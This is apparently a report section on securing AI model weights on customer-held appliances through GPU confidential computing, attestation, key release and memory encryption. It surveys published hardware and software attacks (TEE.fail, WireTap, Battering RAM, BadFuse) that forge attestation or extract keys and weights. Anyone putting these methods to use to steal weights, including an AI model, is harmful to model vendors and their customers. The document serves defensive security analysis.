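Outsiders have had trouble examining this system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together the design of the Hopper generation from scattered documents and experiments, because NVIDIA had not published full specifications. The security firm CENSUS examined attestation and the key hierarchies on machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using open-source tools and Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services. The machines were in Google's cloud, so CENSUS had a tenant's access and could not open the case as an appliance customer could.

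Machines that have not been tampered with can also fail the check. Google Cloud lists a known fault in which a GPU's attestation reports a mismatched measurement, and the workaround is to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service is slow or down, Intel's service returns an error, and the nonce may expire before the check finishes. At a customer site, any of these failures would prevent the model from starting.

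### What NVIDIA leaves out

NVIDIA's two architectures list nearly the same exclusions. The table combines the two lists and adds what each exclusion would mean when the customer holds the machine.

| Outside the protection | Consequence on customer premises |
|---|---|
| Physical attack | The technician and the laboratory face only whatever resistance the chips happen to offer |
| Side channels | An attacker may infer secrets from timing or other traces of a computation |
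| A compromised attestation or key-release administrator | Whoever can edit the approved measurements can approve an altered image and obtain the key |
| Flaws in the program that runs the model | A user with only a prompt box may find an input that exposes protected memory |
| A malicious image supplied by the vendor | The customer's data is at risk, not the weights |
| Logging of prompts and answers by the application | The customer's data is at risk, not the weights |
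| Denial of service | The customer can switch the machine off, which gains it no copy |
| Settings and storage supplied by the host (containers only) | An administrator can feed the program misleading settings or files unless the vendor's software checks them |

The exclusion that matters most to a vendor is physical attack. In its container documentation, NVIDIA says that most physical attacks are out of scope and that the servers should be in physically secure data centres. Here the customer runs the data centre, so following that advice protects the weights from outside intruders but not from the customer.

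NVIDIA's documents differ on which physical attacks are covered. Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic physical attacks" as covered, including interposers on the memory and on the connection between processor and GPU, and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. The 2026 architectures exclude physical attacks without making that distinction. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, an NVIDIA article for developers, lists application flaws and interrupted service as examples of uncovered risks, but not physical attack. A vendor deciding whether to ship its weights should assume only the protection described in the 2026 architectures, which is the narrowest.

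In a talk on shared cloud servers, NVIDIA engineer Zvonko Kaiser argued that attestation is necessary but does not cover the layers that the operator owns, including the physical wiring between chips and the voltage and clock speed. When the hardware is on customer premises, the customer is the operator. Cohere's *Security Model* for a cloud service similarly lists side channels and attacks that need deep physical access as risks that Cohere has not fully eliminated.

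Attacks through a compromised administrator get less attention than laboratory attacks, though they need no laboratory. NVIDIA treats the key-release authority as a separate party that by default does not administer the servers, and it expects the vendor to control the policy for the model's key. If the customer's IT department runs both the key service and the server, this separation is lost, and one person may be able to add an image to the approved list and then launch it.

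### Google's heartbeat

NVIDIA's sequence checks the machine when it starts, while Google keeps checking a connected Dell server that runs Gemini. The server must have a constant internet connection so that it can regularly exchange what Google Cloud calls a heartbeat with Google. This exchange maintains the attestation of the confidential virtual machines and the software that hosts them. If the heartbeat stops for 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

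The attestation uses Intel's remote attestation services for SGX, an older Intel technology for protected areas. The customer must subscribe to Intel's Provisioning Certification Service and send Google the access keys for it. This service supplies the certificates that tie an individual processor's signing key to Intel. Google's check on the customer therefore runs through the customer's own account. The customer could interrupt the supply of certificates but could not forge one, because Intel signs them.

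The heartbeat lets Google stop a running virtual machine by no longer accepting its attestation, for example after a contract ends or a serious flaw is found in the installed software. A check at start-up alone would not allow this, because withdrawing the key at the server has no effect on a machine that already has it until the machine restarts. The heartbeat also limits anyone who steals the server and runs it without a connection to half an hour of use.

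It does much less against someone who has found a way to read the weights, because that person has no reason to unplug the network cable. Half an hour is also a long time for copying data. The server's GPUs hold about 1.1 TB, and one of its 100-gigabit network ports could in principle transfer that much in about a minute and a half.

### When the site is air-gapped

If the appliance has no connection to the vendor, the vendor must put both the verifier and the decryption key on the customer's side of the air gap in advance.

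Supplying the reference data is the easier half of the problem. NVIDIA tells installers to store its reference values on site beforehand because the verifier needs them during the check. Intel's Trust Authority can check GPU evidence with a local verifier, but it still depends on NVIDIA for reference manifests and revocation status. These go out of date, so someone has to carry fresh copies across the air gap. In Intel's sample token, the certificates behind the reference values for the GPU's firmware and driver expire in October and December 2027, while the GPU's own certificate expires in 9999. NVIDIA's tests require the verifier to withhold the key when reference data has expired, so a site that forgot to renew it would be unable to decrypt its model at the next restart.

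Revocation is harder to check at an air-gapped site. The sample token also records that NVIDIA's response about revoked certificates matched a fresh random number, which a stored response cannot do. Such a site has to accept an older response, and until a newer one is delivered, its verifier will keep approving a driver that NVIDIA has since withdrawn. A customer who wanted to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability could delay that delivery.

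A key service in the customer's building needs protection from the customer, who could otherwise attack it instead of the AI server. Vendors can keep the key in a hardware security module, which can use the key without revealing it. The module must also enforce the release rules, or an administrator could authorise use of the key without extracting it. NVIDIA makes the vendor responsible for the policy governing the model's key and the customer responsible for the infrastructure, so at an air-gapped site, a device run by the customer must enforce the vendor's rules.

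Google Cloud's *Encryption at rest* describes how Google's air-gapped product encrypts the customer's data. The drives encrypt themselves with keys from an external hardware security module. A further software layer gives each storage volume its own 256-bit key, which the module also holds. The customer's platform administrators can monitor, audit and delete these keys. This design is sensible for a ministry guarding its files, but a vendor would want to withhold that control over a model. Gemini's weights would need a key that the administrators cannot use, and the document doesn't describe one.

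### What encrypted drives stop

Ordinary disk encryption protects data only while the machine is switched off. When the server starts, it unlocks the drive, and anyone with enough privileges on the operating system can then read the files. A self-encrypting drive therefore does not protect the weights from an administrator of a running server. To keep the weights from the administrator, the vendor has to encrypt them separately, with a key that only the confidential virtual machine receives. The administrator can then copy or back up the file, but only in encrypted form.

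Drives also leave buildings through routine repairs, returns and disposal. According to Google Cloud's *Security best practices*, when Google does on-site repairs to the racks and servers it supplies for connected sites, it removes the drives first and either leaves them with the customer or wipes them and sends them for destruction. It also wipes any data left on hardware that customers return. If the customer doesn't manage its own disk keys, the machine creates a new key and sets up its encrypted storage afresh at every cold start, so a drive removed afterwards is unreadable.

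Leaving drives with the customer is right for the customer's own data. It is also safe for the weights, but only if they have a separate layer of encryption and the key was never on the drive. The same conditions protect the weights from a burglar, a dishonest courier or someone who buys the drive second-hand.

A thief who takes the whole server has the encrypted file but no key to decrypt it, because the memory-encryption keys are lost when the power goes. But the chips are still genuine and would produce the same attestation evidence in another building. If the thief can reach the key service from there, and the service does not check who is requesting the key or from where, it would release the key. The thief could then run the model, though not read its weights, and would have unlimited time to attack the hardware in private.

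Encrypted storage cannot protect a machine that is switched on and already holds the key. The remaining protection is encryption of the memory and of the traffic between the chips.

### Erasing a model by destroying its key

Encryption also lets the vendor delete a copy it cannot reach. Destroying the only copy of the key makes the data unreadable, however many drives hold the encrypted file. This method, called cryptographic erasure or shredding, takes a moment, whereas overwriting many terabytes takes hours and fails on a broken drive.

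AWS Outposts, an Amazon product that places AWS racks and servers in customers' buildings, ties decryption to a small removable device on the front of each unit, called the Nitro Security Key. AWS says that all data on an Outpost is encrypted and that nobody can decrypt it without this device. According to AWS's *Security at the edge*, before returning a unit, the customer turns a small screw that crushes the chip inside the device. The drives can then go back to Amazon with no readable data on them. Losing the device also makes the data unreadable, which AWS gives as a reason to control who can get near the racks.

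AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* says that the removable key, a security chip on the board and a check of the start-up software together protect the drive that stores the server's firmware. Moving the drive and the key to another computer should therefore not be enough to read the drive.

The device protects the customer from Amazon and from whoever handles the hardware next, and the customer decides when to destroy the device. But a vendor with weights on the machine needs to be able to destroy the key without the customer's help. It is not established whether AWS AI Factories, where Claude runs, use the same device.

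At a connected site, the vendor can come close to erasing the model remotely by disabling its key. In one of NVIDIA's acceptance tests, the vendor disables the key and the model must then fail to decrypt at its next start. The vendor can rely on this erasure only if it knows that the key was never extracted. Restarting the machine clears the key from protected memory, but a customer who extracted it while the model was running can still decrypt a saved copy of the encrypted file, even after the vendor deletes its own copy of the key.

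## Encryption while the model is running

After the confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights, they pass through the server's main memory and across the link between processor and GPU, then stay in the GPU's memory while the model runs. If the model spans several GPUs, the results of its calculations also travel between them. The hardware treats each of these places differently.

| Place | Encrypted? | Method | Who holds the key |
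|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Yes | AES-XTS, or the closely related AES-XEX | The processor's memory controller |
| Link between processor and GPU | Yes | AES-GCM | The driver inside the virtual machine, and the GPU |
| The GPU's own memory | No on Hopper; apparently not on the B200 and B300; yes on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Access control where there is no encryption | Nobody, where there is no encryption |
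| Links between GPUs | No on Hopper; yes on Blackwell | Encryption circuits in the link | The GPUs; how they agree on keys is not established |

AES is the standard cipher for turning one 16-byte block of data into another using a secret key. The letters after "AES" identify the method of applying it to longer data, and the choice of method matters a lot here.

### Main memory

Data inside the processor chip is readable. The chip's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, describes key slots in the controller, one for each protected virtual machine. The host's operating system never receives these keys. Intel likewise encrypts everything on the processor's external memory connections. Someone who pulls a memory module out of the server therefore gets only encrypted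 data.

In AES-XTS, the controller encrypts each block as

C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the block of readable data, C is the ciphertext, E_K1 is AES under the key K1, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The controller computes T, the tweak, from the block's physical address with a second key. It computes T again when it reads the block back, so it needs to store only the ciphertext.

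A simplified version with four-bit blocks shows the consequence. Suppose T is 0110 at address A and 0011 at address B, and the cipher turns 1100 into 0111, 1101 into 0010 and 1001 into 1110.

| Write | P | T | P ⊕ T | After the cipher | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value at address A | 1010 | 0110 | 1100 | 0111 | 0001 |
| The same value again at A | 1010 | 0110 | 1100 | 0111 | 0001 |
| A different value at A | 1011 | 0110 | 1101 | 0010 | 0100 |
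| The first value at address B | 1010 | 0011 | 1001 | 1110 | 1101 |

The tweak hides the fact that A and B hold the same value. But writing the same value to A twice produces the same ciphertext, because nothing in the formula changes between the two writes. *Zebrafix* (2025) explains that in AMD's design, the ciphertext at an address changes if and only if the data changes. Someone who watches the ciphertext can't read a value directly but can tell when it changes and when an earlier value comes back.

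This poses little risk to the weights, because the program writes them to main memory once and has no reason to rewrite them. The risk is greater for secrets that a program handles repeatedly, such as cryptographic keys. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers exploited this weakness in 2025 using interposers on the memory modules. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's current processors, stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext. It works inside the memory controller, so it doesn't protect against a probe on the wires beyond the controller.

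### Why makers gave up the older checks

Intel's first protected areas, in the consumer version of SGX, did not have this weakness. Their tweak changed on every write, so the same value gave a new ciphertext each time. This requires a counter for every small piece of memory, which is too many to keep inside the processor. The counters have to sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker could reset them. Intel protected them with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of fingerprints in which each level is used to check the one below and only the top one has to stay on the chip. Altering the memory or restoring its old contents would cause a mismatch in the tree.

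The tree takes up space, and checking it slows memory down. According to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), the tree limited protected memory on consumer chips to 128 MB, and a program that needed more had to keep swapping data in and out. Intel gives a limit of 256 MB for an earlier generation of its Xeon server processors, because the tree used space on the chip and did not expand easily. A model with 400 GB of weights is more than 1,500 times that size. When Intel moved its server processors to AES-XTS in 2021, it dropped both the changing tweak and the tree, and the limit rose to 512 GB per processor.

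*YAVIN* (2026) notes that AES-XTS hides data but does not detect tampering or replay, in which an attacker restores old data. Intel (2026) offers an optional 28-bit check value for each cache line, the small unit in which a processor moves data to and from memory. A random alteration would pass this check about once in 268 million tries. An old line restored with its old check value would also pass, because nothing records which version is current. *SecScale* (2024), a research design, proposes bringing replay protection back to large memories by letting the processor use data slightly before it finishes checking it.

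Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, overstate what the new hardware does when they write that it detects replayed memory in a confidential virtual machine. The claim is reasonable for attacks by software on the host, which the processor's access rules keep out, but too strong for attacks by someone with equipment on the memory modules.

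### The link to the GPU

The processor blocks the GPU from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory, so the GPU must get the weights another way. In the usual method, described by Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU's driver encrypts the data a second time inside the virtual machine and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that anyone on the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext from there and decrypts it inside the chip.

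The driver and the GPU's firmware agree on the key when they first connect, using a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret even if others are listening. The host never holds the key, and the hardware destroys it when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

This link has the protections that main memory lost. AES-GCM mixes a fresh 96-bit number into each message, so the same data gives a different ciphertext every time. It also attaches a tag that no longer matches if anyone alters the message. The receiver keeps its own count instead of using the sender's number, so a recorded message fails the check if an attacker resends it. These checks add little overhead on a link because messages arrive in order and each end needs only a counter for the stream, whereas main memory would need one for every location.

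*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's design, reports that the GPU encrypts the contents of the commands it exchanges with the processor but leaves the command queue's bookkeeping data readable. An observer on the host can use that data to find the queue in memory, which reveals something about what the GPU is doing but does not expose the weights.

An appliance may also run for months under one set of session keys. As of its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) did not support key rotation in Hopper's eight-GPU mode or Blackwell's single-GPU mode. For the Hopper mode, it warned that a sophisticated attacker could record the encrypted traffic and try to decrypt it, and advised users to restart their virtual machines to get new keys. This is among the less worrying gaps because nobody knows a practical way to break AES with 256-bit keys.

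How long are the weights on the link? Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for large encrypted transfers to a single B200. If a vendor spreads 400 GB of weights evenly over eight GPUs, each one receives 50 GB, and

50 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 5 seconds

This assumes that all eight links run at full speed together, which is plausible because each has its own encrypted session. Adding processor threads to one GPU's session doesn't help, and with sixteen threads the speed fell to about half. In the same paper, Asad and Grunseid also report 3.5 GB/s with encryption and 51.6 GB/s without. At those speeds the transfer would take about 14 seconds instead of one. Either delay is small for a model that stays loaded for weeks.

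Newer hardware can drop the bounce buffer and encrypt traffic in the link itself, using two standards, TDISP and IDE. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support both standards. Asad and Grunseid's 2026 system did not yet have this capability.

### The GPU's own memory

The sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights remain encrypted the entire time, including in GPU memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that the weights are unencrypted there, protected by access controls, and that someone who probes the hardware or bypasses the firmware can recover them.

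Jain and colleagues are right about Hopper, according to NVIDIA's documentation. NVIDIA writes that the H100, the first GPU with confidential computing, computes on plaintext data and that its high-bandwidth memory "is not encrypted". NVIDIA considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools because it sits inside the same sealed package as the GPU chip, with no slot for an interposer or exposed wiring for a probe. The H200s in Google's certified Dell server are also Hopper GPUs.

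The evidence for Blackwell is less direct. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts its traffic with external video memory, but contain no such statement for the B200. This is probably because the RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips on the circuit board, whereas the B200 has high-bandwidth memory inside the package. NVIDIA seems to encrypt GPU memory only when the data has to leave the package, so a vendor should assume that the B200 and B300 hold the weights unencrypted in memory.

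Asad and Grunseid's own list of what the hardware encrypts fits this reading. It includes copies to and from the GPU, commands, and traffic between GPUs, but not GPU memory. They also state that they measured speed and did not audit security. Their remark about GPU memory looks like a loose summary rather than a finding.

AWS AI Factories can also use Amazon's Trainium chips, and it is not established whether those encrypt their memory.

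Access control is still an important part of the protection. When a Hopper GPU starts in confidential computing mode, its firmware wipes the memory and sets up a hardware firewall before it opens the connection to the rest of the server. The host can switch the mode off, but the change takes effect only after a reset, and the firmware then wipes the memory again, including the weights. The GPU also disables its performance counters, which might otherwise reveal what it is computing.

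A technician who opens the case has no convenient place to attach a probe. A laboratory would have to open the GPU package and read its memory while the GPU is running, which is difficult but does not require breaking any cipher.

### CloakLM's remedy and its cost

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to use. Software for running models normally loads the layers in order and gives each a long unbroken stretch of memory, so anyone with a raw copy can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one over separate 2 MB pages, and it can reshuffle the pages while the model runs. It also fills the link to the GPU with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data out over it. The changes take about 300 lines of code in two widely used programs, PyTorch and vLLM.

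Researchers tested CloakLM against an attack that copies GPU memory through a modified driver, then tries different orders of the fragments until the rebuilt model gives a known correct answer. The attack rebuilt unprotected models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours, but failed in that time on even a 64 MB model protected by CloakLM. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy out 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

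They found no measurable delay in answering. Shuffling the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the dummy traffic adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. At that rate, a 400 GB model would take about seven minutes longer to load.

CloakLM may not help much on customer premises, because its protection depends on trusting the host's operating system, drivers and virtual machine software, which the customer runs. A vendor could reduce that dependence by running CloakLM inside a confidential virtual machine. But the scattered weights are still unencrypted, and anyone who has the page map can put them back in order. GPUs usually keep such maps in their own memory, so a complete copy of that memory might include the map.

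The experiments also don't show that anyone can read a GPU that is in confidential computing mode. Jain and colleagues used L40S cards. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the feature for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin families, which don't include the L40S. They emulated a second attack, on the link to the GPU, in software because the real attack needs custom equipment. They aim only to raise the attacker's costs, and they accept that someone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover some data.

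### Links between GPUs

GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. Hopper's eight-GPU mode encrypts the link to the processor but not NVLink traffic, so if Google spreads Gemini across the eight H200s in the Dell server, the data those GPUs exchange is unencrypted.

The traffic between GPUs consists mostly of intermediate results, since each GPU keeps its own share of the weights. A layer's output is y = Wx, where W is its weight matrix, so someone who recorded enough matching pairs of x and y could still, in principle, solve for W. The other operations between the multiplications would make this harder, as would having to tap a very fast connection inside the server.

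Blackwell has encryption circuits in NVLink itself, but the software to use them came out after the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still listed a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, so a locked model on a B200 had to fit in that GPU's roughly 180 GB of memory. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption under a newer driver.

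VentureBeat reports that encryption covers every bus on the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, but this does not establish whether data in the memory inside each GPU's package is encrypted.

### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai published the most detailed measurements in June 2026. On one Intel server with eight B200s, they ran each workload twice with the same disks and model files, once in a confidential virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential computing mode and once with neither. They restarted the machine between runs because a GPU left in a bad state had once made a 2 per cent overhead look like 16 per cent.

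| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, a model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, the same model | About 3% |
| One GPU, SGLang as shipped | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, has a large performance loss in confidential computing mode because the GPU must wait for each token to be copied to the CPU. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied. In one test, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74 to 57 per cent. Moving the copying to a separate thread removed nearly all of the performance loss.

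Software settings also determine a second delay. Each piece of work that the processor hands to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because the command crosses an encrypted channel. With another program, vLLM, each round of tokens needed about 185 such handovers, which added more than 2 milliseconds. A program can bundle the work into fewer, larger pieces, which cut the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

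Encrypting traffic between GPUs lowers NVLink's speed by 10 to 18 per cent, and software can't remove this slowdown. Traffic is heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so a longer answer spreads the delay over more tokens and the overall slowdown is smaller. On eight GPUs, the overall slowdown was about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 per cent for answers of 2,048. These figures come from single runs and could be off by a couple of points, but the trend is clear. The headline figure of 1 to 3 per cent therefore applies to customers who want long answers, and the slowdown would be larger for one who uses the model to sort documents into categories.

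The training figure is similarly limited because it leaves out a test with a more compact 8-bit number format, in which each step took 24 per cent longer.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a test of a model with 397 billion weights on a B300 system. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent across fourteen settings, with a median loss of 3.5 per cent. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98 per cent of normal performance describes the better settings. NVIDIA and Confidential.ai both have an interest in reporting a small loss, but their results agree fairly well, and both compared the same workload with the protection on and off.

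With properly configured software, this overhead is too small to justify a vendor leaving the protection off. In NVIDIA's design, the vendor builds the software image, so it can include the patches itself instead of relying on the customer's staff to find them.

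## Attacks on a running machine by someone who holds it

Nobody has published an attack on a locked AI appliance. But the appliances use the same Intel and AMD processor features as ordinary confidential computing servers, and academic teams have broken those features repeatedly since 2024. Some teams used only software, and others spent less than $1,000 on equipment. These attacks are the best public evidence of what customers could do to an appliance in their own building.

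The attacks target Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which each protect a whole confidential virtual machine. DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Processors | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTheft, 2024 | Control of the host's software | None | AMD | Neural network weights |
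| Controlled channel, 2025 | Control of the host's software | None | Intel, with SGX | Weights of a very small network |
| WireTap, 2025 | Open case | Under $1,000 | Intel, with DDR4 | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Open case | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Open case and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 | An attestation key on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD |
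| BadFuse, 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | AMD EPYC Milan | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

### Attacks with the case closed

A site administrator can try the software attacks without touching the hardware. HyperTheft recovered weights by watching how the ciphertext of protected memory changes. The weights stay constant while a model runs, so the leak presumably came through the changing results computed from them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) names ciphertext hiding as AMD's defense against this family of attacks, so HyperTheft is mostly obsolete on current AMD servers.

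In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from a neural network through a different leak, the pattern of memory pages that an SGX program uses. The operating system can observe this pattern, although it can't read the program's memory. A neural network passes each neuron's sum through an activation function, and common implementations of these functions take different paths through the code for different inputs, so the pages used reveal the path. With root access but no physical access, the researchers recovered all the first-layer weights of a network with 11 inputs and, under particular conditions, some weights from deeper layers. About 20 queries per weight gave an average error below 1 per cent.

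Intel says developers must prevent such leaks by writing code whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets. Spielman and colleagues found that popular machine learning libraries widely break this rule because their developers optimised them for speed.

A commercial language model is far larger than the 11-input network in the experiment. At 20 queries per weight, a model with 229 billion weights would need about 4.6 trillion queries, even if the method worked on every layer, which it did not. The experiment also ran the network on the main processor. A locked model does its arithmetic on GPUs, where the host can't watch individual memory pages in this way. The result is a warning to vendors that run a small model, or part of a large one, on the main processor.

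Shen and Qin's own attack, BadFuse, concerns attestation and is more worrying. AMD gives every firmware version its own signing key, so that a flaw in old firmware can't expose the key of newer firmware. The chip starts from a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly, so that each version's seed comes from the one above it:

s(v − 1) = H( s(v) )

Someone with the seed for version 5 can compute the seeds for versions 4, 3 and so on, but not for later versions, because H works in only one direction. The chain starts from the root seed, so whoever has it can compute the key for every version. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They could then forge evidence that a machine was running fully updated firmware.

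AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier one that exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. But AMD cannot remove that flaw from existing chips, because it is in start-up code fixed permanently at manufacture. Shen and Qin found that an attacker can still load old firmware that exploits it. AMD's defence against old firmware was its system of versioned keys, which BadFuse defeats. A vendor can avoid the problem by refusing to deliver to Milan servers, since Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on any newer generation.

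Most other attacks from the host have had better fixes. Shen and Qin list several that exploited flaws in AMD's firmware or microcode (low-level processor instructions that the maker can update), including CacheWarp, StackWarp and RMPocalypse. AMD issued updates and raised the version numbers, so a key service can refuse any machine that hasn't installed them. An administrator can exploit a flaw only until the vendor starts to require the fix, which can take a long time at an air-gapped site.

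### Devices on the memory bus

The 2025 hardware attacks all use an interposer between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail come from nearly the same team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM comes from researchers in Belgium and Britain.

WireTap's interposer reads signals without changing them. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team built it from readily available second-hand electronics and extracted the attestation key from an SGX server. The attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company. The team tried the stolen key against four blockchain networks that admit any machine with valid attestation. They used forged evidence to join the test version of one of them, Secret Network, and received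 the network's shared secret.

Battering RAM uses an interposer to alter the signals so that two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets an attacker reach protected data through an unprotected address. An earlier attack, BadRAM, did this in 2024 with $10 of equipment, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including a check for duplicate addresses at start-up. Battering RAM creates the duplicates only after the check has passed. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, says the attack needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace.

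In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the listening attack to DDR5 memory. They built a setup for intercepting memory traffic for less than $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated test equipment, and note that earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Their setup could observe only one of the server's many memory channels, so they also had to modify the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They extracted the key used to authenticate a machine's attestation from a server with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, which Intel's system rated as fully up to date. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have ciphertext hiding, they extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography library running in a confidential virtual machine.

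The Intel and AMD results differ because the chips handle their attestation keys in different places. *TEE Anchor* points out that on Intel's designs the key passes through main memory, where an interposer can observe it being used. AMD handles its key in the separate security processor that Shen and Qin attacked. The TEE.fail team therefore couldn't use their attack to forge AMD attestation, although they did expose secrets that a program handled inside the protected machine.

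The fall in price changes which attackers a vendor has to consider. RAND's lowest class of attacker, the amateur, can spend up to $1,000 on an operation, and the equipment for all three attacks fits that budget. Developing the first version took far more skill than RAND's amateurs have. Repeating it should take less, because the TEE.fail team has published the interposer's schematics, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. An attack that once required a laboratory is therefore coming within reach of technicians.

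### What a stolen attestation key is worth

A passive interposer does not directly reveal the weights to its owner. Intel's statement on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes the method as matching ciphertext to plaintext for "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. Model weights don't fit that description, unlike the entries that a cryptographic program repeatedly looks up in a short table. A 16-byte AES block holds eight two-byte weights and can in principle take 2¹²⁸ values. Real weights use those values unevenly, but there are still far too many for an attacker to list in advance.

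*TEE Anchor* makes the stronger assumption that an interposer exposes protected memory in readable form. That assumption suits a design meant to prepare for the worst, and it may be right for Battering RAM, which reaches the protected memory itself. But SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM works only on DDR4. Intel's optional memory check values also give its fifth-generation Xeon processors some protection against duplicated addresses, though not against a device that only observes memory traffic.

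An attestation key is a much better target than the model weights in memory. The vendor's key service releases the model key to any machine that presents correctly signed evidence, so someone with a valid attestation key can sign false evidence on an ordinary computer, with no protected memory, and receive the model key there. They can then decrypt the weights, which are easy to copy in encrypted form from the appliance's drives. An attacker who reads a 400 GB model out of memory has to capture all of it accurately, whereas the model key is only 32 bytes long.

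A leaked attestation key works until somebody revokes it, and it affects every vendor and model whose key service accepts the machine it came from. Other leaked data tends to be limited to whatever was in memory at the time.

According to Ritual's essay, Chuang and colleagues produced evidence with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A key service that follows NVIDIA's design would reject these measurements because it compares them with a list of expected values. But whoever holds the signing key can sign the expected values just as easily.

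They also defeated the check on the GPU. Using forged processor evidence, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and its GPU signature was genuine. They then ran AI programs with no protection while passing NVIDIA's confidential computing check. Binding the processor and GPU reports together, as the draft token format for Azure would, helps only if the processor's report can be trusted.

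Protecting the attestation key would not be enough either. In a separate test against Secret Network's software, Chuang and colleagues extracted the program's own private key without using the attestation key, and this gave them the network's master key. An appliance's confidential virtual machine also has to handle private keys when it requests the model key. Those keys could plausibly leak in a similar way, though nobody has shown this.

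### Listening to the power supply

Physical access also lets an attacker measure a chip's power use or radio emissions while it works, without reading memory. Spielman and colleagues call these methods less relevant to data centres because operators guard the servers closely. That reason does not apply when the customer operates the machine.

The BarraCUDA paper reports that small GPUs in edge devices leak weights, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights by power analysis is harder than people think. Power analysis was developed to recover cryptographic keys, which are short, and an attacker can usually confirm a correct guess at once. A model has billions of weights, and an attacker has to recover most of them well enough for the model to work. For a large model on eight data-centre GPUs, power analysis is a less urgent concern than a stolen key.

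### Why the makers leave physical attack out

Intel responded to TEE.fail by writing that the research does not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. It listed the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6, a wider range than the researchers tested. AMD likewise said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Both companies had also called the DDR4 attacks out of scope, and SecurityWeek described them as apparently unconcerned by Battering RAM.

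Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine, which is a fixed circuit. The only fix is therefore to replace the machine. A vendor that ships an appliance on these processors under a five-year contract should expect the attack to get cheaper and better documented during that time.

Outside reviewers often leave out physical attacks as well. Three consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 68 person-days on Google's Confidential Space, a cloud service that runs customers' programs in protected virtual machines. *Confidential Space Security Review* (Gazdag, Brooks and Chlopecki, 2022) reports no vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. The reviewers excluded side channels and attacks with physical access to the processor, citing a focus on practical cases. That was fair for a service that runs only in Google's own buildings,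 but a vendor can't use the review as evidence about a server in someone else's building.

The makers argue that they designed these products for guarded data centres. Google's sites, according to the essay from Ritual, have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An intruder would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live system and take the data out, and several people would probably notice. Keeping interposers out of such a building is much cheaper than redesigning memory encryption for servers with terabytes of memory.

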